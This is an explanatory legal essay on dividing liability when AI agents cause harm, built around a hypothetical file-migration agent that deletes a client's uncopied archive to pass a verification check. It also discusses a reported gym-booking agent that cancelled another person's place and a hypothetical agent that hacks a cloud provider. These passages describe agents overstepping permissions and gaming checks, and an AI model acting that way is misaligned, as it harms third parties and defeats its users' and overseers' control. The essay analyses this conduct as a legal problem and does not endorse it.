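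Ordinary impatience hardly counts as misuse. People routinely say things like "try again" or "I need this tonight" to software and to each other. Even neutral rejections raised Gemma's frustration scores. If a product becomes dangerous under this treatment, it is dangerous in normal use, and the blame stays with the companies behind it.

Persistent abuse is worse manners, but negligence concerns risk to other people. A technician who swears at the agent for an hour is negligent only if he should realise that this might endanger somebody's files, and most people would not expect it to. In the replays, replacing the abuse with neutral messages also made little difference. The abuse is therefore a poor basis for blaming the studio unless somebody had warned the technician.

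The technician can answer a complaint about the abuse by saying he didn't know that pressure affects the agent, but that doesn't answer every complaint. He may never have heard of a desperation vector, but he sets time limits for moving files as part of his job and should know roughly how long copying takes. If he demanded that the agent transfer two terabytes in an hour and knew it could delete files, a court might well find him careless. His best reply is that he expected the transfer to fail without destroying anything.

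Deliberate provocation is different. Suppose the technician has a grudge against the client. He knows the agent refuses to delete files that have no copy, and he has read that it becomes less careful after repeated failure. He feeds it impossible demands and insults until it deletes the archive. He has used the agent as a tool, and its internal state was part of his method. In criminal law, somebody who gets an innocent intermediary to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Mukherjee and Chang think an AI fits this rule very well, since it can carry out the act but can't be guilty of it.

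### When does a user's act break the chain?

Sometimes a later act, called a superseding cause, is so independent of an earlier mistake that the law no longer holds the first person responsible. Not every deliberate wrong qualifies. If a landlord leaves a building's front door unlocked and a burglar comes in, the landlord can't escape blame by pointing to the burglar, because burglary is one of the main reasons for having a lock. The *Restatement* applies the same idea to intervening acts generally, which don't relieve a careless person of responsibility if they are among the risks that made the conduct careless.

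A user's impatience, abuse or ignorance therefore doesn't clear the software firm or the developer of blame, though the user may share it. Some customers will demand the impossible, which is why the firm should have provided a way to stop.

When a technician deliberately provokes an agent into causing harm, the firm's share of the blame depends on the safeguards he had to overcome. If the agent needed a second person's approval before deleting data that had not been backed up, and the technician forged that approval, the firm would have a strong case that he alone was to blame. If a few insults were enough, his malice would make him liable, but it would not absolve the firm. Mukherjee and Chang draw the same distinction for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They would put primary liability on a user who defeats robust safeguards, but say that a developer whose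 safeguards were easy to defeat may still share it.

The client's lawyers should therefore look at the technician's purpose and how hard he had to work. Angry messages sent over a single afternoon suggest abuse, while a series of carefully varied messages, each bringing the agent closer to the forbidden deletion, suggests a plan. A high reading for desperation in the agent would be equally consistent with both.

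### What warning would make abuse blameworthy?

The technician would not learn from a notice that "AI can make mistakes" that his messages might affect the client's files. To make his abuse blameworthy, a warning would have to identify the conduct, the danger and the safer alternative. It would also have to reach him, not just the manager who signed the contract. After the fourth failure, for instance, the screen might show: "Repeated pressure can make this agent delete files it has not copied. Extend the time limit or stop the job."

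Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes a similar view of users who switch off safeguards and let an agent act without approval. That choice may increase the user's share of the fault if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Yao doubts that one permission prompt at set-up does much good once an agent has been running for a long time, but accepts that people may get used to confirmation prompts. If a warning appeared after every trivial error, the technician might dismiss it without reading it.

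If he read the warning and went on berating the agent, he would be knowingly risking other people's property. But the abuse still might not have caused the loss. The sentence about extending the time limit would matter more, because the deadline had a much larger effect in the replays. A studio that ignored that sentence would find it hard to avoid some of the blame.

A good warning could also hurt the firm, because it would show that the firm knew the agent might delete uncopied files. The client could then ask why the software displayed a message when it could have paused the job.

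### The fitness-class booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a case of an agent that did more than its user asked. According to Information Age, a man identified as Andrew asked his personal AI agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to book his gym classes. It reportedly got around the booking system's restrictions and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved him from fourth to third.

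Andrew asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it replied that it couldn't. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. Andrew was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude, but it isn't known which model. Some members of the public doubted his story because he works for a company that sells AI products.

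Nothing in these accounts suggests that Andrew threatened or berated the agent, or that anyone measured its internal state. The case shows only that an agent can choose harmful means without any reported pressure. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, said Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal (ASD, 2026). It linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

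Andrew's request to book classes was innocent. His request to move up the list is a little harder to defend, since somebody else has to lose a place. But he could reasonably have expected the agent to ask the gym or watch for cancellations. If he already knew that it had broken the booking limits, he had reason to supervise it more closely. He was also partly the deployer, because he ran the agent himself and had some control over its access. ASD advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person approve their actions, particularly when they may affect other users. Somebody who ignores that advice after August 2026 will have a weaker excuse than Andrew did.

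The gym's software supplier also contributed by leaving the flaw in place. As with the unlocked door, the agent's use of the flaw doesn't excuse the supplier, because authorisation checks exist to stop people interfering with each other's bookings.

### Judging the agent's log

Yao would have courts divide responsibility by reading the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. The court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

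1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Do the logged steps connect that goal to the harmful act as a means to an end?
3. Was the act within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or affecting a third party?

If the agent's act was a means to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for methods they neither chose nor approved. Responsibility moves to the company that gave the agent dangerous abilities without adequate limits. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He hadn't authorised the payment, but it was a means of getting him to Davos.

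If the agent replaced the user's goal with another, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who departs substantially from the job for their own purposes. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the agent depart from the plan without checking.

The running case is hard to place in this scheme because the second question has two plausible answers. The studio gave the agent a goal, the firm had permitted deletion, and the agent permanently deleted a third party's files without confirmation. Deleting uncopied files is a sensible way to pass the verification test, but it makes no sense as a way to move the files. So the agent chose a bad method if the test counts as part of the goal, and substituted a new goal if it doesn't.

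However a court describes the goal, the blame falls mainly on the software firm, because it built the part of the agent that should have included the confirmation step Yao identifies as missing. The description does affect whether the client must prove carelessness, which is a large consequence for a difference in wording.

The contractor comparison also understates the studio's blame. The technician didn't choose the agent's methods, but he set a target that no honest method could meet. A court can consider that under ordinary negligence law, but a test focused on control over methods may leave it out.

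Yao argues that interpretability is too uncertain to be a basis for deciding these cases, which would exclude the desperation reading. Excluding it is sensible when proving what caused a particular deletion, but goes too far if the reading existed beforehand and somebody ignored it.

### Weighing each link

Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph with people, companies and AI agents as points, and arrows showing who influenced whom. The agents themselves never bear liability. They would weight each arrow as heavy, moderate or light, based on three features of the agent. Its built-in goals are evidence of what its makers intended, the risks it could predict are evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were.

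Their main example is CreatorBot, an invented agent that produces a market report by sending out other agents to copy protected material. The user's arrow is light if they innocently asked for the report and heavy if they told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The developer's arrow is heavy in both versions, because it had installed only weak safeguards and its own tests had shown that the agent would copy protected material.

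In the running case, the software firm would deserve heavy blame because its test rewarded the appearance of a complete transfer and its safeguards didn't protect uncopied files. The developer would also deserve heavy blame if it had seen the model destroy files in tests, but little if sensible testing had revealed nothing. The studio would deserve little blame for the abuse and perhaps a moderate amount for the deadline.

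Mukherjee and Chang's weights confuse blame with causation. They describe a weight as a judgement of how much a link contributed to the harm, yet they derive it from purpose, foresight and care. They also say that their scheme leaves proof of factual causation to the ordinary rules. A jury could give the threat a heavy weight because it was pointless and nasty, even though the replays suggest that it contributed much less than the deadline. The graph would be safer if every arrow required some evidence that removing the conduct would have changed the result.

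### Who chose to rely on the agent?

Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from outsiders whom it harms, based on the incentives that liability creates. Users can decide how far to trust an agent, so if a user suffers the loss, Herbosch would reduce the developer's liability to reflect the user's own carelessness. Outsiders, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car or a patient who doesn't know that a doctor used AI, have no such choice, so leaving the loss with them would not encourage anyone to be more careful.

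The client is an outsider and should be able to claim against everyone who supplied or chose to use the agent. If the deleted files had belonged to the studio, the studio could recover less, because it chose the service and set the deadline.

Herbosch simplifies the supply chain by treating the companies that provide an agent as one developer. The software firm and the model's developer would then count as the developer, and the studio as the deployer. Herbosch adds that similar principles apply when the roles are separate. A deployer's duty of care rises with the information it has, so the more the model's developer told the firm about the model's weaknesses, the more responsibility shifts to the firm. Responsibility also shifts from the firm to the studio according to how much the firm told the studio.

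This gives each company a reason to tell the next one what it knows. It could also tempt a deployer to avoid learning too much, but a court can counter that by asking what a careful firm would have found out. For example, a firm selling a file-moving agent should test it on an impossible job before customers give it one.

### Where the schemes disagree

Under all three schemes, the software firm should bear much of the blame in the original case, but their results differ when the facts change.

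| Change to the running case | Yao | Mukherjee and Chang | Herbosch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have foreseen the deletion | The agent's maker is liable if the agent had substituted a new goal | Nobody is at fault | The agent's suppliers are probably still liable |
| The developer had told the firm that repeated failure leads to deletions | The firm is at fault for not requiring confirmation | The firm's arrow becomes heavier | The firm's responsibility rises |
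| The technician ignored a specific warning | The studio may share the fault | The studio's arrow becomes heavier | The studio's responsibility rises |

The largest disagreement is about harm that nobody could have foreseen. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the victim may then have no claim, because they want to protect developers who acted responsibly. Herbosch would usually not make an outsider bear the loss, though insurance or public money might help cover it where an agent benefits society as a whole. Yao's answer depends on whether the agent was pursuing the user's goal, but a client whose archive is gone has lost the same thing either way.

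They also differ over evidence. Yao would let a court count missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them, which helps a client with no access to the firm's systems. Only Mukherjee and Chang offer an obvious way to use the desperation reading, because they treat a system's own risk alerts as evidence of what its maker should have foreseen. If a probe had flagged rising desperation before deletions on earlier jobs, and the developer or the firm had seen the alerts and done nothing, the alerts would count heavily against that company. A reading first taken after the archive was gone would not, because nobody could have acted on it in time.

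## How is the loss divided when several parties are at fault?

How much the client in the running case recovers depends partly on where they sue. With the same percentages of fault, they could be entitled to $90,000 in California and nothing in Maryland. If the software firm is bankrupt, the state's law also determines whether the client or the other defendants must absorb the firm's share. The agent can't hold a share of the fault, so its desperation isn't part of the calculation, though it might influence the jurors who set the percentages.

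### When the victim is partly at fault

Suppose, for illustration, that a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the developer for warning nobody after seeing its model destroy files in tests. It assigns 35% to the software firm for giving the agent no way to stop, 15% to the studio for setting an impossible deadline, and 10% to the client for handing over the only copy of the archive.

Under comparative fault, the court reduces the client's compensation by the client's own share of the fault, which leaves $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally follow it, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026.

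Ten states apply comparative fault no matter how large the victim's share is. Another 35 deny compensation once the victim's share reaches a threshold. The threshold is 50% in ten of these states and 51% in the other 25, where a victim who is exactly half to blame still recovers half the loss. South Dakota compensates only victims whose negligence was slight.

The client's 10% is well below both thresholds, but the thresholds could matter if the lost files belonged to the studio. Suppose the studio had ignored a warning about its deadline and a jury found it 50% at fault for a loss of $100,000. It would recover $50,000 in Texas, which has a 51% bar, and nothing in Colorado, which has a 50% bar. At 51% fault, it would recover nothing in Texas either, but could still recover $49,000 in California. In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), the law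 professor Nora Freeman Engstrom explains that critics call this sudden cutoff a "knife-edge problem". The criticism is fair because nobody can measure fault to the nearest percentage point.

### When a defendant can't pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the client would have to collect $40,000 from the developer, $35,000 from the software firm and $15,000 from the studio. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of them, and that defendant can then normally recover the others' shares.

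Joint and several liability once applied in every American state, but most have since modified it, according to the law firm Kennedys. Some states now apply it only to a defendant whose share of the fault is large enough. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Texas, which requires a majority share, and Pennsylvania, where the threshold is 60%. The EU's new product-liability directive allows joint and several liability when two or more companies are liable for the same damage.

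The table shows what the client would recover under each combination of rules.

| Rule | Everyone can pay | The software firm is bankrupt and pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault with several liability | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative fault, with joint and several liability only for a defendant at 51% or more | $90,000 | $55,000 |
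| Comparative fault, with the bankrupt firm's share spread among everyone else at fault | $90,000 | $84,615 |

The 50% and 51% bars on victims would not change any of these figures, because the client is only 10% at fault.

Under joint and several liability, the developer and the studio must cover the bankrupt firm's $35,000. American courts usually divide a missing share in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court raised two solvent parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. By the same method, the developer would pay about $65,455 and the studio about $24,545.

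A victim who was at fault may also have to bear part of the share that a defendant cannot pay. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), another California court upheld a judgment that divided an insolvent defendant's share between the driver who was suing and one of the other defendants. The last row of the table uses this approach, which costs the client another $5,385.

Kennedys gives the usual argument for joint and several liability, that leaving an innocent victim uncompensated is worse than overcharging a defendant who did little wrong but can pay. The argument is strong for the client, who had no say in which firm the studio hired. But the rule can be harsh on the studio, which might have to pay six times its own share if the developer were bankrupt too. Still, the studio chose the firm and could have asked whether it was insured.

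A state's rules can be generous to some plaintiffs and harsh to others. Alabama keeps full joint and several liability, according to the American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026), as well as contributory negligence. A blameless client there could collect the entire $100,000 from the studio, but a client who was 1% at fault would get nothing.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Real jurors never give an AI system a percentage, so verdicts can't reveal who ends up with the blame that jurors might have given it. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. They taught the participants simple tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

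- A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her.
- A man gave his friend an AI system's diet plan and added his own advice to fast. The friend ignored a warning to see a doctor and damaged his kidneys.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for other users.
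- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. To free up space, it deleted old data from a server he shared with a neighbour, and most of the data belonged to the neighbour's shop.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money. They could revise their answers while an on-screen calculator showed how much each party might owe.

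In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% of answers about the deleted data, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and just under 10% of those about the diet. The system had clearly contributed to the harm only in the novel and data cases. One participant gave the AI system 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company behind it none. Another gave the system 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

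### Where the blame went

Once participants could no longer blame the AI system, they had to assign its share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call blame that moves to the victim or the user "blame leakage", and they measured it in two ways.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI system's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. The proportional measure assumes only that the other three parties' shares should all grow by the same factor. If *a* is the AI system's original share, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the deployer's shares before and after the change, then

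absolute leakage = *a* − (*D*₂ − *D*₁)

proportional leakage = 100*D*₁/(100 − *a*) − *D*₂

Three participants who judged the case about the novel show the difference. All three began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system.

| New shares (victim / deployer / user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | None | None |
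| 12 / 47 / 41 | 8 points | None |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | 25 points | 17 points |

Participants blamed the AI system in 97 of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%): to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). This measure excludes two answers that gave the AI system all the fault, because they had no other shares to scale up.

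The 27% figure is better evidence that people treat victims and users unfairly than the higher figure from the absolute measure. The absolute measure usually counts it as leakage when a juror scales up everyone's share, although that juror hasn't singled anyone out. The 27% figure is still uncertain, because no comparison group reconsidered its answers with the AI system still available to blame, so some participants may have changed their minds for other reasons.

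Leakage could reduce a victim's award. Suppose a juror in the running case assigns 20% of the blame to the agent, 32% to the developer, 28% to the software firm, 12% to the studio and 8% to the client. Scaling up the human and corporate shares to total 100% produces the division used above, and the client is entitled to $90,000. If the juror instead splits the agent's 20% equally between the studio and the client, the client's share rises to 18% and the award falls to $82,000. In a state with contributory negligence, moving one percentage point to a blameless client would bar the whole claim.

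### Do jurors adjust the percentages to get the result they want?

If jurors know that a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing, they might assign 49% out of sympathy. In the final phase, a third of the participants learned about comparative fault and several liability, which have no thresholds. The others each learned about one rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, a 50% bar, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability for a defendant who is at least 51% at fault.

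Participants moved across a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers when they had learned about one, and in 3 of 131 when they hadn't. Across all four rules, knowing about the threshold made an outcome that favoured the victim about 4 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No rule had a clear effect by itself.

The participants who did cross a threshold tended to give other reasons or none. One reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation both times. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming a fact that the case didn't contain. The experiment doesn't rule out larger effects, especially for the 51% rule on joint liability, where the interval extends to almost 15 points.

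### The proposed exception

Nguyen and colleagues propose that joint and several liability should apply when two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single loss. Under this rule, if jurors shift blame from the AI system to a user with little money, the victim could still collect the user's share from the deployer. The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but make exceptions for certain kinds of pollution. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could be costly for small AI companies.

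The exception would not help when blame moves only to the victim, because the victim's own share reduces the award under either rule. It also fits the running case badly, because in the experiment one company both developed and deployed the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues leave out a separate developer because they expect the developer and deployer to divide the cost by contract, but a contract with a bankrupt deployer is worth little. Applied literally, the exception might make the studio pay the software firm's $35,000 as well as its own $15,000, while the developer paid only its own $40,000. A legislature that adopted the exception should extend it to developers.

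The experiment is a limited guide to real trials. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each read a one-paragraph case alone, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. Every victim had also contributed to the harm, for example by ignoring advice to back up data. Jurors may be less willing to shift blame to someone who had nothing to do with the AI system.

### Would evidence of desperation make jurors blame the agent more?

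A juror who hears that the agent was "desperate" might see it as more like a person and so blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. At the end of their study, participants rated how far the AI systems they use can make plans, exercise self-control, feel pain and feel pleasure. People who gave higher ratings blamed the AI systems in the cases only slightly more, if at all. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure, and neither was clearly different from zero.

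This is weak evidence against the worry. Two-thirds of participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, which left little variation to study. The questions were also about AI in daily life, whereas a jury in the running case would hear an expert describe the state of one agent just before it deleted the files. None of the four cases mentioned such a state, so its effect on jurors is untested. Researchers could test it by adding a reading of the agent's state to the case about the deleted data, and describing that reading as high desperation to half the participants and in neutral technical language to the other half.

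The reading might instead turn jurors against whoever seems to have caused the desperation. The shares of fault that participants assigned largely matched their views about who had caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who could have prevented it. A party that ranked higher on these measures than another received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Evidence of desperation might therefore have its greatest effect by changing jurors' views about which person could have prevented the deletion.

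### The moral crumple zone

In the running case, that person could easily be the technician. His abuse made little difference to how often the agent deleted files in the invented replays, but his insults are in the log, and "he shouted at it until it snapped" is a simpler story than one about a missing stop button.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

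One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing.

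Operators don't always take the blame. When a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could only have known about the malfunction from patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. The studio's technician couldn't see the agent's internal state either, which should help him if the lawyers explain it properly.

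Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but the experiment suggests that mock jurors can behave similarly. Some of the AI system's blame moved to the user in 48 of 97 answers by the absolute measure and 16 of 95 by the proportional one. The idea only partly fits the running case, because although the technician had little control over how the agent reacted to insults, he did choose the deadline and can fairly be blamed for that.

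### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide fault between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault when a decision covered by the law breaks state anti-discrimination law. It covers important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, that an automated system materially influences. The state's 2024 AI act contained no rule for dividing fault, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

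If an applicant is awarded $50,000 because an employer's hiring software unlawfully rejected them, a developer who is 60% at fault owes $30,000 and an employer who is 40% at fault owes $20,000. The developer is liable under this rule only if the employer used the software in a way the developer had intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. The law creates no new joint and several liability. It also says that using an automated system is no excuse for breaking the law, so it would not help the employer to show that the software had been in an unusual internal state.

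The governor signed the law in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law would not help the client in the running case, because losing an archive does not involve discrimination.

The client would rely on Colorado's general rule, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*, under which each defendant pays only its own share unless the defendants deliberately planned the wrong together. A jury can assign fault to somebody the client hasn't sued. If the client sued only the software firm, the firm could name the developer and the studio as partly responsible and so reduce its own payment to $35,000. It couldn't name the agent, because the rule covers only persons. The judge must tell jurors how the client's own share of the fault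 would affect the award, including that a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. This instruction doesn't cover the effect of the split among the defendants, so jurors wouldn't learn from it that a bankrupt defendant's share is lost.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree in advance who will bear the final cost. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's liability. Suppose the developer's terms require the software firm to cover any claim arising from the firm's agent. The client can still collect $40,000 from the developer, which then recovers it from the firm. The firm pays $75,000 in total, although it was only 35% at fault. If the firm is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little, but the developer still owes the client its own share.

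A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can claim from the other. If the contract between the firm and the studio caps the firm's liability at the $2,000 fee, the cap doesn't bind the client, who never agreed to it. But suppose the client used joint and several liability to collect the whole $90,000 from the studio. The studio would want $35,000 back from the firm but, depending on the cap's wording, might recover only $2,000. A small business should therefore check the liability cap before hiring an AI agent.

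Indemnities can weaken the incentive to be careful, because a developer that can pass on every claim has less reason to fix its model. Colorado's new AI law voids indemnities between developers and deployers that cover a company's own unlawful discrimination. The state's legislature had already restricted similar clauses in construction contracts after finding that builders were using them to pass on the cost of their own negligence. Neither restriction would apply to a contract about moving files.

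The new law still lets companies insure against these claims. Insurance spreads the cost among many customers and makes it more likely that a victim will be paid. If the software firm's policy excluded losses caused by AI, the firm would still owe the client $35,000 but would have to pay it from its own funds. A few such claims could bankrupt a small firm, and under several liability the client would then lose the firm's share.

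## Who should pay when everyone took reasonable care?

Under negligence law, if the developer, the software firm and the studio were all careful, none of them owes the client anything, and the client bears the loss. Strict liability would move the loss to one of the companies. The argument for it is strongest when, as here, the victim never chose to rely on an agent. Strict liability would also give developers less reason to avoid finding out what happens inside their models. But US courts are unlikely on their own to adopt it for AI, and few of the proposals that lawmakers made in autumn 2026 would help this client.

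### The running case with nobody at fault

Suppose the developer ran 30,000 impossible file jobs before release and saw no deletions. The firm's instructions are calm, and the agent can stop and ask for help at any time. It can only mark files for deletion, and a separate program deletes each one after checking a list of completed copies. The technician is polite and allows plenty of time.

A faulty cable makes the last transfer fail repeatedly. The agent adds the uncopied files to the list of completed copies instead of stopping, and the program deletes them. The developer's probe later shows that the "desperation" reading rose with each failure, as in the original case.

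A court has to judge the firm by what a careful company would have done before the accident, and this firm had already done more than most. It could also have stopped the agent from editing the list, but somebody can always think of another precaution afterwards. The developer's tests were reasonable too. If the agent behaves this way in one in 50,000 failed jobs, a developer that ran 30,000 tests had a 55% chance of never seeing it.

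### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would produce cases like this. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot always predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible, in the traditional sense, for some of the harm they do.

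Other philosophers think he gave prediction too much weight. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm points out that self-driving cars and military robots work under human supervision and for human purposes, so the people in charge can be responsible for them much as a manager is for a team. By that reasoning, the software firm is responsible because it put the agent to work and could change or withdraw it. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no gap exists, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with machines. John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but welcomes some of them, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the blame for it. His reason hardly applies here, because nobody had to sacrifice the archive.

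The most useful reply comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Their *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates blame for wrongdoing from the duty to explain oneself to others, the accountability of public officials, and the duty to prevent future harm. In the changed case nobody is to blame, but the firm can still explain what happened and the developer can still correct the model.

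Someone can owe compensation for harm without being to blame for it. An insurer pays for fires it didn't start, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that no inspection would have caught. Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for the lost archive, but somebody other than the client could still have to pay for it.

### Singapore's discussion paper

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, is the fullest official treatment of this problem. It records the views of a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

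Three months before the fitness-class booking became news, the group discussed a similar invented case. Alice tells her agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to check with her before doing anything sensitive. A cloud company holds the personal details the agent needs, but its service is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class might fill up. It hacks the cloud company and accidentally exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

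The group disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen this. Some members thought hacking was too abnormal an escalation for a personal assistant. Others replied that everybody knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk. That reply is too broad by itself, since a company that foresees only that "something may go wrong" doesn't know what to prevent. The group also considered a better answer, the rule from *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. Losing data is an obvious risk of moving files. So in the changed running case, the harm was foreseeable, but the client's negligence claim still fails because nobody was careless.

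For losses that remain after everyone has taken precautions, IMDA suggests considering how transparent each company was, whether those who bear the risk also receive the benefits, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. More specifically, a court or legislature might look at:

- whether the companies clearly disclosed the agent's limits and its foreseeable ways of failing
- how far their disclaimers and contracts shift the risk, and whether the law should limit this
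- what insurance they had arranged

Disclosures and disclaimers make most sense between parties who deal with each other, and the client never saw either. Comparing risks and benefits is more helpful, because all three companies gained from using the agent and the client gained very little. This suggests that the companies should pay, but not which one. The paper makes no policy recommendations, and most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases.

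### Who controls the risk?

The usual argument for strict liability starts from activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, applies this argument to the most powerful models. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill for US states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar them from arguing in defence that the model "acted unexpectedly". The Act would exempt deployers and users, because they can do little to test or repair the model.

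The bill would not cover the client's $100,000 loss. It applies to 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. More than 10,000 clients would have to suffer the same loss in one year to exceed $1 billion.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks more broadly whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The challenge is fair, but many ordinary activities also carry some risk that care can't remove. For example, drivers who hit somebody without being careless usually owe nothing under American negligence law.

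Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. This fits the traditional American test, which considers an activity's value to the community and how common it is, since moving files is both useful and common. English and Singapore law can impose strict liability when something dangerous escapes from a person's land. Some members of the Singapore group compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to such an escape, but others didn't want to call agents dangerous in that sense.

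### Who can spread the loss?

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers.

Suppose the developer's customers run 100 million file jobs a year, 1% of the jobs fail, and the agent destroys data in one failed job out of 50,000. That makes 20 losses a year. At an average of $20,000 each, they cost $400,000, or less than half a cent per job. Customers would not notice a price increase that small, but the $100,000 loss could ruin the client.

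The client could have bought insurance too, and lawsuits are an expensive way to transfer money. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell make this point against product liability generally in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They also argue that companies already have reason to make widely sold products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones. That argument is weaker for the client, who wasn't a customer and may not have known an agent was involved.

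### Incentives and innovation

Shavell's earlier paper, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), showed that strict liability affects a decision that negligence doesn't. Both rules encourage a company to take precautions that are worth their cost. But a careful company pays nothing for the harm it causes under negligence, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to do the risky thing at all, or how often. If ordinary copying software could handle most of the company's migrations, only strict liability would give the company a financial reason to use that software to avoid the agent's rare disasters.

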